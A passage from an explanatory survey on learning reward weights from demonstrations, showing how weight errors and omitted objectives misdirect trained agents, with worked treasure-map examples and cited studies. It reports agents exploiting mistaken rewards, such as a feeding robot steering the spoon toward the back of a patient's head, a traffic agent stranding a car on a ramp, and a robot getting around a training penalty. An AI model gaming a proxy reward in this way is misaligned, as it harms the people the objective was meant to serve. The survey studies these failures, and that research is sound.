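The liver data show a similar pattern. In the ordered model, benefit makes up for need at an almost constant rate when the difference in need is below 60 days. A weighted sum could describe those decisions well, but it would fail for larger differences, where the required benefit rises sharply until no benefit is enough.

Dong and Zeng also point to a standard result that supports weighted sums. In convex problems, every Pareto-optimal decision is best for some set of weights. A problem is convex if any blend of two available options is also available and scores at least as well on every objective as the same blend of their scores. Weights can therefore represent any one Pareto-optimal decision in such a problem, however the person reached it, but the same weights may not predict the person's next decision.

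Weights are also easy to check and correct. A transplant surgeon can see that one day of need is worth 1.6 days of benefit in the single-reward model, and object that this should not apply to the sickest patients. Engineers can then add a limit and keep the weights for the other cases. The ordered model has six fitted numbers instead of two, and the effect of changing a tolerance is harder to predict. To find out whether they need the extra complexity, engineers can fit weights to some of an expert's decisions and test how well those weights predict the rest. Preferably, the test would also include decisions with much larger stakes or decisions made by someone else.

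## How wrong weights misdirect training

Lu and colleagues warn that a small error in the weights can make a system learn a significantly different policy. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, for example, if the expert's treasure weight is 0.49 and the learner trains a submarine on 0.51, the submarine fetches the treasure worth 124 instead of the one worth 122. How much this harms the expert depends on how different the two trips are.

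### What a small error costs

The earlier bound limits the utility lost by training on the inferred weights ŵ instead of the true weights w. The loss is at most (w − ŵ)·(V* − V̂), where V* and V̂ are the return vectors of the best policies under w and ŵ. This is at most the size of the error in the weights times the size of the difference in returns. If training stops short of the best policy under ŵ, the bound grows by the shortfall in utility under ŵ.

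In the treasure environment, the two weights sum to one, so an error in one causes an equal and opposite error in the other. The bound is therefore the error in the treasure weight times the sum of the extra treasure and the extra steps. The trips to 122 and 124 differ by two units of treasure and two steps, so an error of 0.02 can lower the score by at most 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. The actual loss is 0.04, out of a score of about 51. It is half the bound because the expert's weight is 0.01, half the error, away from the corner weight of 0.5, where the two trips tie.

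The same error loses more utility at the other end of the range, where neighbouring treasures differ more. An expert with a weight of 0.075 wants the treasure worth 34, but a submarine trained on 0.055 fetches the one worth 1, which loses 0.625. On this map, an error of 0.02 never loses much more than 0.7. The policy can change abruptly, as Lu and colleagues say, but utility does not drop abruptly, because the old and new policies are equally good at the corner weight where the policy changes.

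To test an inferred weight, Lu and colleagues recommend measuring the squared difference between the returns it produces and the returns the true weight produces. For the trips to 122 and 124, that difference is 8 whatever the expert's weight. But the utility lost by making the wrong trip depends on the weight. An expert with a weight of 0.49 loses only 0.04, while an expert with a weight of 0.9 loses 1.6. Researchers who simulate their experts know the true weights, so they can report the utility loss directly.

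### The same error on a new map

An error in the weights causes a large loss only if it leads to a policy with very different returns, which can happen in a new environment. Suppose the expert's true treasure weight is 0.55 and the learner infers 0.75. On the original map, both weights lead to the treasure worth 124, so the error causes no loss. The table shows the effect of the same error on two constructed maps, each with one extra treasure further out.

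| Extra treasure | Compared with fetching 124 | Change in score at 0.75 | Change in score at 0.55 | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 in 23 steps | 2 more units, 4 more steps | +0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| 184 in 139 steps | 60 more units, 120 more steps | +15 | −21 | 36 |

The submarine takes the extra treasure both times, though the expert would have preferred it to stop at 124. Each extra treasure adds half a unit per step, which is enough to justify the extra steps at the submarine's weight of 0.75 but not at the expert's 0.55. The second trip continues for 30 times as many steps beyond 124, so the loss is 30 times as large. Longer trips at the same rate would increase the loss without limit, even though the error in the weight would still be 0.2.

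Nothing on the original map could have revealed this error, because every demonstration there has the same return vector under either weight, and a submarine trained on 0.75 would lose no utility. Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between two rewards accounts for this dependence on the environment by taking its transitions and discount factor as inputs, so two rewards can be close in one environment and far apart in another.

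A small error in the reward can also misdirect training if the agent can collect the mistaken credit repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give some credit to a step on the way to a goal, as well as to the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can earn another. If staying at the intermediate step earns an average of M/20, the agent does best by staying there and never going on to the goal.

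An inference method could easily make this mistake. An expert who always surfaces for air before a long dive appears to value surfacing, so the method would give surfacing some weight if it were on the list of objectives.

### Objectives missing from the list

A learner can also infer the wrong weights because its objectives leave out something the expert cares about. Some of the missing objective's influence on the expert's behaviour then looks like a preference about the listed objectives.

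Suppose the submarine burns two units of fuel per step, and the expert has weights of 0.1 on time, 0.4 on fuel and 0.5 on treasure. Each step lowers the expert's weighted reward by 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9, so an extra step is worthwhile only if it adds at least 1.8 units of treasure, and the expert fetches the treasure worth 122. A learner whose objectives include only time and treasure infers a treasure weight between 0.333 and 0.5. Under those weights, the time saved by skipping a step is worth one to two units of treasure. The expert values that time at only 0.2 units, and the fuel saved at 1.6.

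On this map the mistake is harmless, because steps and fuel always change together. Suppose a shortcut against a strong current reaches the same treasure in nine steps instead of 17 but burns 90 units of fuel instead of 34. The learner's submarine takes the shortcut, because it saves eight steps and is no worse on any listed objective. The expert values the time saved at 0.8 and the extra fuel at −22.4, so the shortcut leaves the expert 21.6 worse off. Every weight compatible with the demonstration leads to the same choice, so a better estimate within that range would not help.

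Leaving an objective out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so the same bound applies. However, an optimiser incurs no penalty no matter how far an omitted objective falls. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Limited resources force a trade-off between the attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute.

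Their example is a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers ask only for revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system shifts resources evenly from the other two to these, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and a check at that point would show a clear improvement. The total then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and diversity and well-being reach zero.

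Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, roughly, the harm has no limit if every large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Neither condition holds in every environment. In the treasure environment, for example, a small fuel tank would limit the damage.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people and finds conditions under which optimising their goals can still be catastrophic.

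### Noticing that no weights fit

A learner may be able to detect a missing objective by checking how well its best-fitting weights explain the demonstrations. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this with the noisy-expert model by inferring the precision β together with the weights, rather than fixing it in advance. If even the best weights make a demonstration look nearly random, the inferred β is low, which suggests that the list of objectives omits what the person cares about.

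In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's objectives were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high precision and the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's objectives, precision was low for every set of weights, as it should have been.

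The method failed when participants did the same thing from a different starting position. Some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop as well as the body, and the robot inferred with high precision that these participants cared about the laptop. The submarine's fuel is an extreme case of this problem. A learner without fuel on its list of objectives can explain the trip to 122 perfectly, so the check does not detect that fuel is missing.

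Low precision can also come from clumsiness. When Bobu and colleagues asked participants to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's measure gave the highest score to moving the cup straight to the table and keeping it there, so the weights were unclear from single demonstrations, although all 12 together identified them correctly. Adding objectives does not necessarily help, because it creates more ways to explain a demonstration wrongly. More varied demonstrations help because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

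The same researchers used the estimate of β when people pushed the robot arm to correct it. If the listed objectives explained a push poorly, the robot barely changed its weights. In one illustration, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, and a standard learner misread the pushes as a preference about distance from the table. The learner that estimated β mostly avoided this error, but it did not learn to keep the cup upright.

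### Experiments with wrong rewards

Two studies from 2022 trained agents on wrong rewards and measured the results. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons between runs. A program made the comparisons using a known true reward. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

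| Simulated task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so poor training does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, most of the recorded runs approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction correlated with success. The network rewarded the direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Test accuracy stayed high because the test runs came from the same source as the training runs and almost never reached that area. In another test, a reward with 99.5% accuracy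 on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the network that learned the reward. The robot's feeding success fell from 97% to 4%. The network put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the hidden information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. This is direct evidence that reward learning can wrongly attribute a missing objective's influence to the remaining objectives.

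These rewards came from flexible networks with many inputs, some of which, such as joint speeds, were unrelated to the true reward. A learner that fits two or three weights to well-chosen objectives can go wrong in fewer ways. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came closer to that case by hand-writing nine wrong rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Four kept the right objectives but changed their weights. The other five replaced an objective, left one out or measured it in only part of the environment.

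As the agents' networks grew larger, true performance fell in only one of the four cases with wrong weights, but in four of the other five. This fits the view that omissions are more dangerous than moderate errors in the weights, though nine hand-picked cases cannot establish it. One of the weightings that appeared harmless here caused harm in a different test. In the Atari game, agents trained with too little weight on smooth movement improved at first and then got worse by the true reward as training continued.

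Some failures appeared suddenly as networks got larger. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway by slightly slowing the others. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. In most of the nine cases, the wrong reward and the true one were positively correlated, so a high correlation in ordinary operation is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

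### Language models trained on several rewards

Developers now also infer reward weights for language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) presents a method called PARED. The developer chooses a few named features of a response, and PARED uses expert demonstrations to infer a reward as a function of those features. The model then writes new responses to the same prompts and trains on that reward. This improved the base model, and it further improved a model that had already trained on the demonstrations in the ordinary way. These gains show that an inferred reward can be good enough to train on, but not that it matches the experts' own priorities. A feature that the developer leaves out can still cause the problems described above.

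*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of what happens when a reward mixes what people want with something irrelevant:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is how acceptable a response really is, s is a feature that people's comparisons happened to favour, and α is the share of the reward that reflects acceptability. If α is 0.7, a response with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.63, while one with q = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.72, so training shifts the model towards the second, less acceptable response. The paper includes an example in which training lowers true acceptability even though the reward looked predictive before training.

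Length is a familiar example of such a feature. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites work showing that longer responses account for most of the gains from training models to be helpful. Its experiments combine several rewards with equal weights, and the helpfulness reward is the number of words, capped at 120 or 150. A separate conciseness reward favors shorter responses, so equal weights in effect set a preferred length.

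In the same experiments, a classifier of toxic language measures harmlessness. The score was already 0.999 out of 1 before training, so it could barely rise whatever its weight. The classifier also does not detect politely worded answers to dangerous requests. A listed objective can therefore fail to measure what people care about.

### Safeguards and their costs

A learner can keep the whole range of compatible weights and choose cautiously across it, as Huang and colleagues do. Cherukuri and Lala likewise propose an algorithm for training a policy under a cone of inferred rewards. However, different cautious rules can lead to different choices. The table shows the results of three rules on the map with the extra treasure worth 184, using the weights from 0.5 to 1 that the original demonstration allows.

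| Rule | Treasure fetched | Loss if the true weight is 0.55 | Loss if the true weight is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the midpoint, 0.75 | 184 | 21 | 0 |
| Make the largest possible loss as small as possible | 184 | 21 | 0 |
| Make the lowest possible score as high as possible | 124 | 0 | 51 |

The second rule, minimax regret, picks the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. Going on could lose at most 30, if the true weight is 0.5, while stopping could lose 60, if it is 1. The submarine therefore goes on, which is the wrong choice for the expert with a weight of 0.55. The third rule protects that expert but causes a large loss for the other. Lazzati and Metelli point out that even the minimax choice may be too risky, in which case the learner needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Here, asking the expert one question about the trip itself would be enough.

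A still more cautious approach is to ignore the demonstration and guard against all possible weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing a response as a game between the language model and an opponent that picks the weights on objectives such as accuracy and harmlessness. The opponent puts weight on whichever objective is doing worst. This protects users whose weights are unknown, but they can also lose a lot. In the treasure environment, the worst-case weights put all the weight on time, so the submarine would always fetch the nearest treasure. An expert with a weight of 0.55 would lose nearly 60.

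Engineers can use the bound on utility loss to quickly check a system before anyone uses it in a new environment. If the learner infers a weight of 0.75 and the true weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the error is at most 0.25. They multiply this error by the difference in returns between the candidate trips. The result is 1.5 for the treasure worth 126 and 45 for the one worth 184, so only the second needs further examination. The check requires a simulation that predicts the returns accurately, and it doesn't cover objectives that nobody has listed.

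Engineers can also watch the trained system and revise the weights. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model revises the weights over five rounds, using statistics on the agent's performance and a user's description of the desired behaviour, such as driving fast without leaving the track. Each round needs another training run, and the statistics show only problems that somebody thought to measure.

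Another option is to compare a new policy with one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that measured how differently the two policies act, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tests. A new policy may also differ from the trusted one because it is better. Tien and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training by penalising behaviour unlike the recorded runs, but the robot learned to get around the penalty and performed even worse.

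A reward that is easier to read may help people find mistakes before training. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write a reward as code that explains an expert's demonstrations. Policies trained on these rewards performed well compared with imitation methods on tasks that included simulated robots and Android phones. An engineer can run the code on invented cases, such as a shortcut that burns more fuel. However, a missing term is harder to notice than a wrong one, so someone still has to think of testing fuel use.

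Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies for incomplete goals. The robot could leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain on the mentioned ones is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody can list the unmentioned attributes. Or people could update the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes where a change would matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these updates steadily improve the outcome if the robot never wastes resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.
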